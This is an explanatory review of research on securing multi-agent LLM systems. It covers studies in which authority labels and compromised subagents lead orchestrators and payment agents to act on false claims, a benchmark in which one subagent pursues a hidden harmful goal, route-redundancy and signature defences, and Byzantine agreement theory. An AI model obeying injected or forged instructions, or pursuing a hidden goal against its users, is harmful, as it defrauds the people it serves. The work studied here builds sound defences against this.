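Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick on invented tasks of this kind, though not every model was used in every study. Each task had a version in which the claim was true and a version in which it was false, with identical text. The model could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. It could not tell from the text whether the claim was true, so a label could only make it more or less willing to act.

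In one study of 60 tasks, the researchers varied what the model read about the source. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the protected action, first when the claim was false and then when it was true.

| Label on the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 56.7% | 98.3% / 95.0% |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 46.7% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
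| Verified identity | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Out of date or out of scope | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 46.7% / 48.3% |
| Irrelevant metadata | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 83.3% | 95.0% / 98.3% |

The "verified identity" label stopped Nemotron from acting on both false and true claims. Metadata that conferred no authority raised its rate of acting on each to 83.3%, so it is doubtful that Nemotron was responding to the identity itself. Llama acted on almost everything, although a visibly outdated label halved its rate. Claude made no payments in this study, correct or incorrect.

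An earlier study with 24 tasks gave a different result for Claude. In that study, the label described the sender as both authenticated and having delegated authority. With the label, Claude's rate of acting on false claims rose by 33 to 42 percentage points and Nemotron's by 33 to 38. A model may be right to rely more on a sender with delegated authority, but the label increased reliance on false claims about as much as on true ones.

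The path a message took made little difference by itself. When the final wording was held constant, none of the 27 comparisons between routes met the researchers' threshold of 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, ten of the 27 comparisons met it, though no single effect appeared in three of the four models. In the setting for which the paper gives figures, switching from one route to another cut completed actions on false claims by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and raised them by 7 for Llama. The routes differed in several respects, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

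### Requests and completed actions

The runtime study shows most directly what a software check adds. Each model faced 240 cases with a false claim and an invalid proof. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of them and Llama in 54.2%, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude in none. The tool carried out none of these requests. Zhu and colleagues stress that this result follows from the design, because the tool runs the formula and rejects anything that fails it. After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the true state, and it chose the safe step every time.

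The models reacted to some defects in the proofs. Of the ten kinds the researchers tested, only the reuse of an old proof clearly deterred at least three of the four models. It cut requests by 73 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3 for Llama. A model can read a date in the text, but it can't detect that a signature fails a mathematical test unless software reports the result.

The authority cut limits what an attacker can prove, but models may request actions without valid proof. When no signer was compromised, a false claim could not have a valid proof, yet Nemotron still proposed the protected action in 40% to 50% of false cases, while Claude never did. When one compromised signer was enough for a valid proof, Claude's rate rose to 40%. Under the two-of-three rule with two compromised signers, its rate was only 3.3%, but it also acted on just 0.8% of true claims, so the stricter rule may have removed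 most of its usefulness.

In a separate test, the tool received valid proofs of false claims. All the false actions went through when enough signers were compromised, and none did when there were too few. Llama was the only model tested because the researchers had selected models partly for behaving as expected in a pilot. The test therefore confirms how the mechanism works but provides little evidence about models in general. The researchers also tried to test communication, authorisation and execution together, but they discarded the results because intermediate agents broke the required message format.

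### How a displayed identity sways an orchestrator

Labels also influence which subagents an orchestrator believes. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark in which an orchestrator works with four subagents. One has a private goal that leads toward harm, such as running a poisoned clean-up script, and the other three serve the user. The list of subagents can show which model each one is, whether it is a top-tier or cheaper model, and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, and these labels can be false. The study covers 27,826 valid runs from eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in three harnesses.

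When another subagent had contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still adopted the risky subagent's advice or let it carry out the work in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100% across the 16 combinations of model and harness. In the main harness, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 74.6% of tasks with false family labels, up from 25.9%, and that response governed the action in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone, but the set of models behind the labels also changes in the examples they print, so some of the difference may come from the models.

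In a test with one orchestrator, MiniMax M3, proving that the labels were true increased the harm left at the end of a task in all three harnesses. The largest increase was from 17.6 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale, and the smallest was 0.2 points. Proof that a subagent runs a certain model doesn't show whether someone has given it a harmful goal, but it makes the subagent more credible. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm got slightly worse in two of the three harnesses, so hiding the labels improved the orchestrator's decisions more reliably than it improved the outcome.

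The timing of a correction mattered. In runs where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and received contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases when the orchestrator changed course before the first action and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. The harm from a completed dangerous action remained 96.1% of the time. Payments are similar, since the money may be gone before anyone objects. This favours checking when the tool is called over reviewing the finished task.

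### A rate and a rule

A defender of training can reply, with some evidence, that better models resist more attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 almost never requested an action with an invalid proof, while the two open models did so more than half the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. If the trend continues, the tool's check will have fewer and fewer invalid requests to block.

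But a model's resistance is measured per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At GPT-5.4's rate of 0.8%, a hundred attempts would give the attacker a 55% chance of obtaining at least one request. Claude had no failures in 240 trials, but even if those trials were independent, that would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%. They shared 48 tasks, so they provide less evidence than independent trials would. The rate also depends on the situation, and Claude's rose by a third or more when a label mentioned delegated authority. Nobody in that study optimised the text against the model, as a determined attacker would.

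The tool's check follows a fixed rule, so it rejects an invalid proof every time, however persuasive the accompanying text. This holds only if the code is correct, the keys are safe and every payment passes through the check, but engineers can inspect those conditions in advance. Nobody can yet inspect a model and establish that no wording will persuade it. For high-stakes actions that are hard to reverse, it is better for the model to decide whether to request the action and for software to decide whether to allow it. Training the model still helps by reducing bad requests, and it may be the only defence where no rule exists.

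A software check also has limits, because it verifies neither that a signed claim is true nor that a permitted payment is the one the user wanted. The freshness test covers only the age of the proof, so an approval signed a minute ago passes even if the facts changed thirty seconds later. A misled orchestrator's payment order also passes if the policy lets the orchestrator approve that amount alone.

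A two-of-three policy would require a second signature, which helps if the second signer checks something other than the invoice, such as the supplier's details on file. If all the signers believe the same false invoice, the attacker gets two signatures without compromising any keys. The authority cut of two depends on honest signers not endorsing unsupported claims, but a convincing invoice can make a false claim look supported.

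## What can be guaranteed when relayed instructions carry no signature?

The tool that Zhu and colleagues tested rejects false approvals because it checks signatures, but few agent systems sign the messages they exchange. Without signatures, a payments agent can still ask other agents what the orchestrator told them, or compare copies of the same order received by several routes. Around 1980, computer scientists working on aircraft computers worked out how much such comparisons can establish.

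*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) describes a problem that arose in the design of SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control. Its processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. Simple majority voting was not enough, though the designers had at first assumed it would be. A faulty processor can equivocate, sending different values to different neighbours, so that the working processors count different votes and reach different results.

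### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story. A commanding general must send an order to several lieutenants, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. Some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may say anything to anyone. A solution is a procedure that meets two conditions whatever the traitors do:

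- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator is the commander and the subagents are the lieutenants. A loyal member follows the agreed procedure. A traitor has a Byzantine fault, meaning it may behave in any way.

Suppose the system paying invoice 118 also has a bookkeeping agent, which records each payment in the accounts. A compromised orchestrator could order the payments agent to pay $40,000 and tell the bookkeeping agent to record $4,000 to hide the theft. The first condition rules this out, because both agents must act on the same figure. The second condition protects a loyal orchestrator's order against the other members. If the orchestrator ordered $4,000, the payments agent must act on $4,000 even if another agent claims the figure was $40,000.

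Neither condition guarantees fidelity. An orchestrator that believes a false invoice can follow the procedure exactly and send every agent the same order to pay $40,000. If the payments agent then pays, both conditions hold. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for sensors. A faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading, and their method can only ensure that all the processors use the same one.

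### What the theorems assume about messages

Lamport and colleagues call an unsigned message an oral message. Its sender controls its entire contents, so a traitor who passes on an order can change it at will. They make three assumptions about how such messages travel:

- Every message that a member sends arrives correctly.
- The receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- The receiver can detect that a message is missing.

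In the theory, a broken communication line violates the first assumption and counts as one more faulty member. The third assumption requires a deadline. If a message takes at most *μ* to produce and deliver, and two members' clocks differ by at most *τ*, then a message due to start at time *T* should arrive by *T* + *μ* + *τ* on the receiver's clock. This deadline is hard to set for agents because their models may take seconds or many minutes to respond. If it is too short, slow but loyal agents look like traitors, but lengthening it delays everybody. The members also need a default order to follow when no message arrives. For the generals the default is to retreat, and for a payments agent it should presumably be to pay nothing.

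Agent systems have most trouble with the second assumption. A traitor who could send messages in other members' names could cast several votes. Lamport and colleagues therefore require that a faulty processor cannot impersonate a working one, which in practice meant fixed lines between processors. If messages pass through a switching network instead, its nodes may also be faulty, so the designer has to count them among the possible traitors. The brokers and API routers that carry agents' messages today are such nodes.

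The theorem about four generals does not apply to four models that simply read each other's text, because it assumes that the receiver knows who sent each message, and a language model reads all its input as one sequence. If the payments agent's model is meant to follow the majority of the messages it reads, one compromised agent can write a single message stating that the orchestrator, the bookkeeping agent and an auditor all confirm $40,000, and the model may count three votes. Ye and colleagues found that an injected command succeeds more often when the model's internal state more strongly represents it as the user's words.

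The harness has to restore the assumption before any of the theorems apply. It can give each agent a separate connection and take the sender's name from the connection, never from the message. It can also accept one vote per connection, count the votes in code and pass only the result to the model. Adding names to a message then adds no votes. Some harnesses already have a place for such a check. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code session that receives a message from another session checks it before the model sees it, then delivers, holds or drops it. A held message reaches the model only if the user approves it or a later settings change allows it.

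Separate connections help only if they belong to separate parties. If the bookkeeping agent and the reading agent send through the same account, the harness must treat them as one sender.

### Why three members cannot withstand one traitor

A system might have only an orchestrator, a payments agent and a bookkeeping agent, one of which may be compromised. All three can talk to each other directly, and the harnesses identify every sender correctly. The payments agent receives an order from the orchestrator for $4,000. It asks the bookkeeping agent what the orchestrator said, and the bookkeeping agent answers $40,000. Either the orchestrator or the bookkeeping agent could be lying.

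| Message | If the bookkeeping agent is the traitor | If the orchestrator is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to payments agent | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Orchestrator to bookkeeping agent | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Bookkeeping agent to payments agent | "I was told $40,000" | "I was told $40,000" |

The payments agent sees the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both columns. If the bookkeeping agent is the traitor, the orchestrator is loyal and the payments agent must act on the orchestrator's order for $4,000. Since the payments agent cannot tell the two situations apart, it must also act on the $4,000 order when the orchestrator is the traitor.

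The bookkeeping agent is in the same position when the orchestrator lies. It has an order for $40,000 and hears from the payments agent that the figure was $4,000. It can't rule out that the orchestrator is loyal and the payments agent is lying, so it must act on $40,000. Two loyal agents have now acted on different orders, which breaks the first condition.

Further questions would not settle the matter, because the traitor can keep answering as a loyal member would in the other situation. But Lamport and colleagues advise readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, having seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give a rigorous proof that holds for any number of rounds of messages. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) presents a shorter proof that Fischer, Lynch and Merritt devised later.

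Their proof begins by supposing that a working procedure for three members exists. Take two copies of each member's program. One copy of the orchestrator, O, has the order $4,000, and the other, O′, has $40,000. Call the copies of the payments agent P and P′ and those of the bookkeeping agent B and B′, and connect all six in a ring:

O – P – B′ – O′ – P′ – B – (back to O)

Each program has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, as it would in a normal group of three, so it runs as usual. Any two neighbours in the ring could be the two loyal members of a real group of three whose traitor is secretly running the other four programs and passing on their messages. The pair would behave identically in both settings, so whatever the procedure guarantees for loyal members must also hold for them in the ring.

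- O and P are a loyal orchestrator with the order $4,000 and a loyal subagent, so P acts on $4,000.
- O′ and B′ are a loyal orchestrator with the order $40,000 and a loyal subagent, so B′ acts on $40,000.
- P and B′ are two loyal subagents with a traitorous orchestrator, so they act on the same order.

These results contradict each other, so no such procedure can exist. Roughgarden notes that letting the members make random choices doesn't really avoid the result. The traitor in this proof has to invent messages from loyal members, which is why signatures change the answer.

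### The general bound

A system that uses unsigned messages needs *n* ≥ 3*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* traitors, so one traitor requires four members and two require seven. Before Pease and colleagues published this result, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

The general bound follows from the three-member case. Suppose some procedure let 3*m* or fewer members withstand *m* traitors. Divide the members into three groups of at most *m*, and have each of three computers run all the members of one group. If one computer is hostile, at most *m* members are traitors, and the procedure still works. The three computers would then withstand one traitor among them, which is impossible.

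Settling for approximate agreement doesn't help. Suppose the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander names. The commander could then use 1:00 as a code for "attack" and 2:00 as a code for "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other one and copies that decision, or retreats if the other is undecided too. Three generals could then turn approximate agreement into exact agreement, which the proof rules out. The same reasoning applies to subagents that only need to agree on a payment to within a few dollars.

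### Four members, worked through by hand

Adding an audit agent brings the system to four members, enough to withstand one traitor. Lamport and colleagues' procedure for this case has three steps:

1. The orchestrator sends its order to each of the three subagents.
2. Each subagent tells the other two what it received.
3. Each subagent now has three values, one from the orchestrator and two from its peers. It acts on the value that occurs at least twice, or on the default if all three differ.

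The table shows two cases. In the first, the orchestrator is loyal and orders $4,000, but the compromised audit agent reports the order as $40,000 to the payments agent and $9,000 to the bookkeeping agent. In the second, all the subagents are loyal, but the orchestrator sends them conflicting orders.

| Traitor | Subagent | From the orchestrator | From its peers | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit agent | Payments | $4,000 | $4,000 and $40,000 | $4,000 |
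| Audit agent | Bookkeeping | $4,000 | $4,000 and $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Orchestrator | Payments | $4,000 | $40,000 and $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Orchestrator | Bookkeeping | $40,000 | $4,000 and $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Orchestrator | Audit | $40,000 | $4,000 and $40,000 | $40,000 |

If the audit agent is the traitor, each loyal subagent still has two honest copies of the order, which form a majority whatever the audit agent sends. If the orchestrator is the traitor, all three subagents end up with the same three values, though in different sequences, so they must reach the same result whatever the orchestrator sent. If it had sent three different amounts, no subagent would have found a majority or paid.

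Because the orchestrator lied in this example, the procedure makes the payments agent pay $40,000 even though it received the right amount, $4,000. Both conditions still hold, since the second applies only when the commander is loyal. The agreement does not stop the theft, but it has some value because the accounts now show a $40,000 payment that a person may notice.

The payments agent could do better by working out who lied. If the orchestrator were loyal, both peers would have to be lying, but the procedure allows for only one traitor, so the payments agent can conclude that the orchestrator lied. The bookkeeping agent cannot conclude this, because a lying payments agent would explain everything it has seen. The procedure puts agreement first because a general who alone refuses to attack may cause a disaster, but a payments agent that stops and alerts the user usually causes only a delay.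 For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, a harness should probably treat such a contradiction as a reason to stop, even if the agents then fail to agree.

To withstand *m* traitors, when *m* is more than one, each lieutenant acts as commander for the value it received and sends it to the others using the version of the procedure that withstands *m* − 1 traitors. If the original commander is loyal, most of the lieutenants are loyal too, and their reports form the majority. If the commander is a traitor, at most *m* − 1 traitors remain among at least 3*m* lieutenants, so the *m* − 1 version still works.

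The procedure takes *m* + 1 rounds, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that every solution needs relays of this length. If each message is sent separately, the total grows from 9 with one traitor among four members to 156 with two among seven and 3,609 with three among ten, although members can combine many of them. Software can copy short messages with little computation, but having a language model read and restate each one would take much more. A program that compares exact text would also be unable to distinguish a harmless paraphrase from a lie.

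Chu argues that classical guarantees of this kind do not apply to networks of language-model agents, partly because the models' outputs vary at random. This randomness matters much less for relaying an order than for having several agents each work out an answer and compare results, because the harness can copy the order exactly without involving the model.

Chu's other objection is harder to answer. The theory assumes a fixed and known limit on the number of traitors, but in agent networks compromise can spread from one agent to the next. The procedure doesn't measure this limit, *m*. The designer chooses it, and the guarantee no longer holds if the choice is too low. Suppose the three subagents run on the same model and all read invoice 118. Text that steers one of them is likely to steer the others, so a system built to withstand one traitor may have three.

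### Routes through a delegation tree

The procedure for four members also assumes that every member can send messages directly to every other. In a delegation tree, agents normally exchange messages only with the agent above them and the agents below. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) and *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) established that when some links are missing, agreement is possible if and only if the traitors number less than a third of the members and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network.

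By Menger's theorem from graph theory, a network of connectivity *k* has at least *k* routes that share no relay between any two members. Dolev's condition therefore requires 2*m* + 1 separate routes to withstand *m* traitors. A loyal sender sends one copy of its message along each route. Each traitor sits on at most one route, so at most *m* copies are altered or lost, and at least *m* + 1 arrive intact. The receiver accepts a value once *m* + 1 routes have delivered it, because the traitors cannot produce that many matching copies of any other value.

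With only 2*m* routes, the count can end in a tie. If *m* = 1, the payments agent might receive $4,000 by one route and $40,000 by the other, and it couldn't tell which relay changed the figure. Adding loyal agents elsewhere in the network doesn't help, since their messages must pass through the same two relays.

The receiver must also know that the routes are separate. A hostile relay could produce many copies of a false order and attach an invented list of relays to each. In Dolev's scheme, each loyal relay adds to the list the name of the neighbour that handed it the message, rather than its own name. A traitor's name then appears on every copy it sends out, at the latest when the next loyal member receives it, and the receiver counts all those copies as one route. This again depends on every member knowing which neighbour a message came from.

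A tree has exactly one route between any two members, so its connectivity is one. Setting 2*m* + 1 ≤ 1 gives *m* = 0, so the tree cannot withstand even one traitor. Suppose the orchestrator gives the invoice to a purchasing agent, which then instructs the payments agent. If the purchasing agent changes $4,000 to $40,000, the payments agent receives only that copy of the order and has nothing to compare it with. Dolev observes that almost any faulty processor in a tree can prevent agreement. The exceptions are presumably members at the ends of branches, since they relay no messages.

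A designer can add routes by having the orchestrator also send the order to the bookkeeping and audit agents, each of which forwards an exact copy to the payments agent. With three routes, the payments agent can still recover the order if one relay is hostile. This differs from usual delegation, in which an agent in the middle of a tree writes a new instruction for the agent below it. The routes must also not share infrastructure. If one platform carries all the messages, every route depends on it, no matter how many agents are added.

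A direct connection from the orchestrator to the payments agent is simpler. If the assumptions about delivery and sender identity hold, the payments agent can determine what a loyal orchestrator ordered without any voting. It needs the other subagents only to detect an orchestrator that gives different subagents different orders.

Delegation trees also change during a run as agents create and stop subagents. Maurer, Tixeuil and Defago (2014) point out that the rule of 2*m* + 1 routes depends on Menger's theorem, which holds only for static networks, and they derive a separate condition for networks that change over time. A harness that relies on the simple rule should therefore keep the routes fixed until the message arrives.

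### MIRROR: one message over several routes

*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) applies route counting to language-model agents that communicate through third-party gateways, which decrypt each message and could alter it. Its system sends the same message over several gateways, brokers or network paths.

The sending agent's model writes the message once. Software then converts it to a standard sequence of bytes and computes a digest, a 32-byte value that SHA-256 derives from those bytes. Of the *k* = 2*t* + 1 routes, *t* + 1 carry the full message with its digest, and the other *t* carry only the digest to save bandwidth. The receiver accepts a digest if more than half of all *k* routes deliver it, then takes the message from any full route whose contents match that digest. A route that delivers nothing still counts toward *k*, so an attacker can't lower the threshold by blocking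 messages.

With five routes, three carry the order to pay $4,000 and two carry only its digest. An attacker who controls two of the five routes can replace the order with one for $40,000 and compute a matching digest. The receiver then has two reports of the false digest and three of the true one. At least one full copy of the real order always arrives, because three routes carry it and the attacker controls only two.

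The protection comes from the majority of honest routes, not from the digest alone, which anyone can compute. Lun and colleagues state this as a theorem. If an attacker controls *c* < *k*/2 routes, the receiver will not accept an altered message, except with negligible probability, and can recover the original whenever a majority agrees. The theorem requires that honest routes deliver identical bytes, that nobody can find a second message with the same digest as a given one, and that the sending and receiving agents are both honest.

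The limit of one half is looser than the limit of one third in the generals problem because MIRROR only protects a message in transit, which is easier than making several receivers agree. A compromised orchestrator can send the figure $40,000 over all five routes and win a unanimous vote, or send $40,000 to the payments agent and $4,000 to the bookkeeping agent and win a unanimous vote at each. An order from a misled orchestrator also arrives intact. The receiver also has to know that the five routes carry only the orchestrator's messages. If a gateway let any customer send under the orchestrator's name, an attacker could gain a vote without breaking in.

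Each route that fails by accident reduces the number of hostile routes the receiver can tolerate. If an attacker controls two of five routes and a third is down, only two honest digests arrive. The receiver then rejects the message, so the attacker has blocked the payment but not changed it. To stop replays, the sender includes a sequence number and a time in the message bytes, so that an old order does not match the current one.

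### How many routes are really separate

An attacker who breaks into one provider controls all the routes that run through it. Lun and colleagues therefore divide the routes into groups that could fail together, and show that the guarantee survives the loss of any one group only if every group has fewer than half the routes.

| Five routes | Largest group | Withstands one compromised provider? |
|---|---|---|
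| All at one provider | 5 | No |
| Two providers, split 3-2 | 3 | No |
| Three providers, split 2-2-1 | 2 | Yes |

The 2-2-1 split withstands the loss of any one provider but not of any two, because any two control at least three of the five routes. A designer can check this before switching the system on, but only to the extent that they know which companies the providers depend on. If the two larger providers resell the same company's infrastructure, that company controls four of the five routes.

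The experiments do not test whether routes are separate in practice. All the test routes were parallel requests to one backend, so by the rule above they count as a single group. A program rewrote the messages on some routes to simulate hostile ones, for instance by inserting a malicious function into code the agents were writing.

With five routes, the attack succeeded 0% of the time when the program controlled one or two of them and 100% of the time when it controlled three or more. Lun and colleagues point out that this jump at one half follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It also shows that such a system gives little warning before it fails, since losing a single route can remove the defence entirely instead of weakening it gradually.

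Comparing MIRROR with undefended systems and with a model acting as judge is more informative. The judge read messages between agents and blocked those it classified as tampered with. In a test with the MetaGPT framework and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks on two sets of programming tasks succeeded 90% and 100% of the time without a defence, and never with MIRROR. The judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system and stopped only some of the attacks. MIRROR used no extra tokens, because its checks do not use a model.

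In other tests the judge stopped nearly all attacks, but with the CAMEL framework it also blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. A payments agent that refused almost half of its legitimate orders would be of little use. Still, a judge evaluates the content of a message, so it might flag a strange order from a compromised orchestrator, whereas MIRROR would deliver it unchanged.

MIRROR itself adds repeated network traffic and a wait for enough routes to respond. Lun and colleagues did not measure this delay. Small formatting differences could also make an honest route look hostile, for example if one gateway changes a line ending before the receiver computes the digest. The researchers think an attacker's most promising target is the software that standardises the bytes, but they did not test attacks on it.

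Their software also replaces routes that disagree with the majority. An attacker who cannot alter an honest route may be able to slow it down until the system replaces it. After enough such replacements, the attacker could hold a majority without breaking into any more routes.

Lun and colleagues present MIRROR as an option for organisations that cannot easily issue, store and replace keys for each other's agents. For organisations that can, they recommend digital signatures, which reveal tampering even when a message travels by a single route.

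## How much do signatures improve the guarantee?

With three members and unsigned messages, the payments agent could not tell whether the orchestrator had sent conflicting orders or the bookkeeping agent was lying about the order it had received. If the orchestrator signs its orders, the bookkeeping agent can no longer tell that lie, because it cannot forge the orchestrator's signature on an order for $40,000. Lamport and colleagues showed in the same 1982 paper that signatures remove the one-third limit, so the loyal members can agree no matter how many of the others are traitors, as long as messages arrive on time.

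### The signed-message algorithm

The algorithm's one new assumption is that nobody can forge a loyal member's signature or change a signed message without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. Traitors may still share their keys and sign in each other's names.

If every message carries a signature, the receiver doesn't need the connection to identify the sender, since impersonating a loyal member would require forging its signature. This is a large practical gain for agents because the harness needs only the right public keys, rather than a separate trusted connection to each agent.

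To withstand *m* traitors, the members follow three steps:

1. The orchestrator signs its order and sends it to every subagent.
2. When a subagent receives a properly signed order that is new to it, it adds the order to a set. If fewer than *m* other subagents have countersigned the order, it adds its own signature and sends the order on to every subagent that has not yet signed.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each subagent applies the same fixed rule to its set. It obeys the order if there is exactly one and follows the default if there is none.

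Designers can choose how members respond when the set holds several orders, provided that every member uses the same rule. Lamport and colleagues mention taking the median. For payments, paying nothing is safer, because the median could be an amount picked by a proven traitor.

Suppose a compromised orchestrator sends the payments agent a signed order for $4,000 and the bookkeeping agent a signed order for $40,000. Each subagent forwards its order to the other, so both have the set {$4,000, $40,000}. Because the orchestrator's signature is on two different orders, both subagents know it is a traitor, and neither acts on the orders. In the earlier example with unsigned messages, even a fourth member did not prevent the $40,000 payment.

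If the bookkeeping agent is the traitor, it can still claim that the orchestrator ordered $40,000, but the payments agent's harness discards the claim because it has no valid signature. The payments agent's set contains only the real order, so the agent pays $4,000.

The payments agent must wait for this exchange to finish. If it pays as soon as one valid order arrives, the comparison may reveal the theft only after the money has gone.

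### Why a late order needs more signatures

A compromised orchestrator could try to exploit the deadline by sending nothing until just before the exchange ends, then sending the payments agent a signed order for $40,000. The payments agent would have no time to forward the order, so it would pay while the bookkeeping agent followed the default.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog on distributed computing, uses this attack to explain a rule that Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong devised. Under this rule, an order that arrives in round *k* counts only if *k* different members have signed it, starting with the orchestrator.

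If the orchestrator and the audit agent are traitors in a system of four members, the exchange needs three rounds to withstand them. The traitors can put two signatures on an order for $40,000. If the payments agent receives it in round 2, it adds its own signature and sends the order to the bookkeeping agent, which receives it in round 3. If the traitors hold the order back until round 3, the payments agent rejects it because it lacks a third signature. Only the bookkeeping agent could have supplied that signature, and it would then already have had the order. In general, with *m* traitors, any *m* + 1 signatures must include one from a loyal member, which will have sent the order to everyone.

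Decentralized Thoughts notes that the 1982 description of the algorithm doesn't seem to state this rule. Lamport and colleagues give matching deadlines later in their paper, where a member waits for a message with *k* signatures until *T*₀ + *k*(*μ* + *τ*). *T*₀ is the starting time, and *μ* and *τ* are again the longest message delay and the largest clock difference. A programmer who copied only the three steps could miss the deadlines and leave the system open to the attack.

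### Fewer messages, but no fewer rounds

In the original algorithm, members relay every new order, so the number of messages can grow exponentially with the number of traitors. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) has each member relay only the first two different orders it accepts, since two are enough to prove that the sender is faulty. Ten members then need at most 180 messages, whereas the unsigned procedure needs 3,609 when three of the ten are traitors. The 1983 journal version reduces the total further, to the order of *n* times *m*.

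The number of rounds stays at *m* + 1, and Dolev and Strong proved that no algorithm can work in *m* rounds. The simplest case has one possible traitor and one round, so the subagents must act on what the orchestrator sends them without consulting each other. Suppose some algorithm worked in this case.

- If the orchestrator sends $4,000 to both subagents, it may be loyal, so both must act on $4,000.
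- If it sends $4,000 to the payments agent and $40,000 to the bookkeeping agent, the payments agent still sees an order for $4,000 and acts on it. The bookkeeping agent must agree with it, so an order for $40,000 leads the bookkeeping agent to act on $4,000.
- If it sends $40,000 to both, the bookkeeping agent therefore acts on $4,000, although a loyal orchestrator may have ordered $40,000.

Signatures can't prevent this contradiction, because the orchestrator can properly sign every order it sends. With more traitors, the proof uses a longer series of runs, and some loyal member can't tell each run from the next. Hiding a change made in an early round requires another traitor in each later round, so *m* traitors can hide it for *m* rounds but not *m* + 1. The result holds even if the traitors only fail to relay messages.

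Dolev's "crusader agreement" is a weaker goal that takes only two rounds. Some loyal members may accept an order while others know that the sender is faulty, but no two loyal members accept different orders. That may be enough for payments, where stopping usually causes only a delay.

The tolerance of any number of traitors also has conditions. It applies when one member sends an order to the rest. *Scalable Composition of Byzantine Agreements under Reorder Attacks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that fewer than half of the members can be traitors if every member starts with its own value and the loyal members must keep any value they all share. Decentralized Thoughts gives the same limit when an outside party reads the result later. For example, a bank that receives the signatures after the exchange can check who signed, but not in which round each message arrived.

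### When messages have no reliable deadline

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies systems in which message delays are only partly predictable. Either delays have a limit that nobody knows, or the members know the limit but delays stay within it only after some unknown time, much like in an online service that recovers from an outage. In both cases, signatures no longer reduce the number of members needed to withstand *m* traitors.

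| Limit on message delays | Members needed without signatures | Members needed with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Known and always respected | 3*m* + 1 | *m* + 2 |
| Unknown, or respected only eventually | 3*m* + 1 | 3*m* + 1 |
| None | No deterministic guarantee, even against one crash | No deterministic guarantee, even against one crash |

The figure *m* + 2 is the smallest possible, because agreement means nothing without at least two loyal members.

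The proof for partly predictable delays divides the members into three groups, each of which can be a single agent. Suppose the payments, bookkeeping and audit agents each start with a figure for invoice 118 and must agree on one. If they all start with the same figure and none is faulty, they must agree on that figure.

- The bookkeeping agent has crashed, and the other two have $4,000. They can't wait forever, so they settle on $4,000, since the silent agent may merely be slow and have the same figure.
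- The payments agent has crashed, and the other two have $40,000. They settle on $40,000 for the same reason.
- Nobody has crashed, but the audit agent is a traitor. The payments agent has $4,000 and the bookkeeping agent has $40,000. The audit agent gives each of them a signed statement that matches its own figure, while messages between the two loyal agents are slow to arrive.

In the last case, the payments agent sees exactly what it would see if the bookkeeping agent had crashed, so it settles on $4,000. The bookkeeping agent likewise settles on $40,000. The audit agent's two signed statements would expose it, but the loyal agents can't compare them in time.

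With at least 3*m* + 1 members, Dwork and colleagues' protocols never let two loyal members settle on different values, however late the messages are. They finish once delays return to normal. This trade-off suits payments, because an outage then causes a delay rather than a disagreement.

Designs for language-model agents often assume the easier case. *DecentLLMs*, the system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), gives every agent a signing key and assumes that message delays stay within a limit fixed in advance. The delay assumption is more reasonable when harnesses relay the signed orders without running a model, but network failures and overloaded servers can still delay messages beyond the limit.

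If delays have no limit, even honest members may never decide. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, assumed that nobody lies, every message eventually arrives and at most one member crashes. The members have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a crashed member from a slow one. Under these conditions, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision.

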